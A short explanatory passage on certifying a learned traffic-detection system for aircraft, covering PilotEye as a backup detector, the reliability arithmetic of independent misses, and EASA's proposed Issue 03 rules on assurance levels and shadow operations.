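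Developers can set a lower reliability requirement for the learned component if the aircraft has other protection. AOPA describes PilotEye as a backup for existing traffic-avoidance systems. If PilotEye and an existing system each missed one aircraft in 100, and their misses were independent, both would miss only one aircraft in 10,000. But PilotEye also looks for birds, gliders and parachutes, which often carry no equipment that the older systems can detect. The pilot's eyesight is then the only other protection, and haze makes these objects harder for both the pilot and the camera to see.

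Under the proposed Issue 03, EASA could lower a learned system's required assurance level by one step if the system made operations safer on balance, though never for the most catastrophic failures. The developer would first need convincing evidence of that benefit. The same document describes "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real flights without influencing them. A hundred aircraft that each flew 1,000 hours a year would collect 300,000 hours in three years. Finding out what a traffic detector had missed would require an independent record of the traffic. Retraining the model would restart the count of hours.
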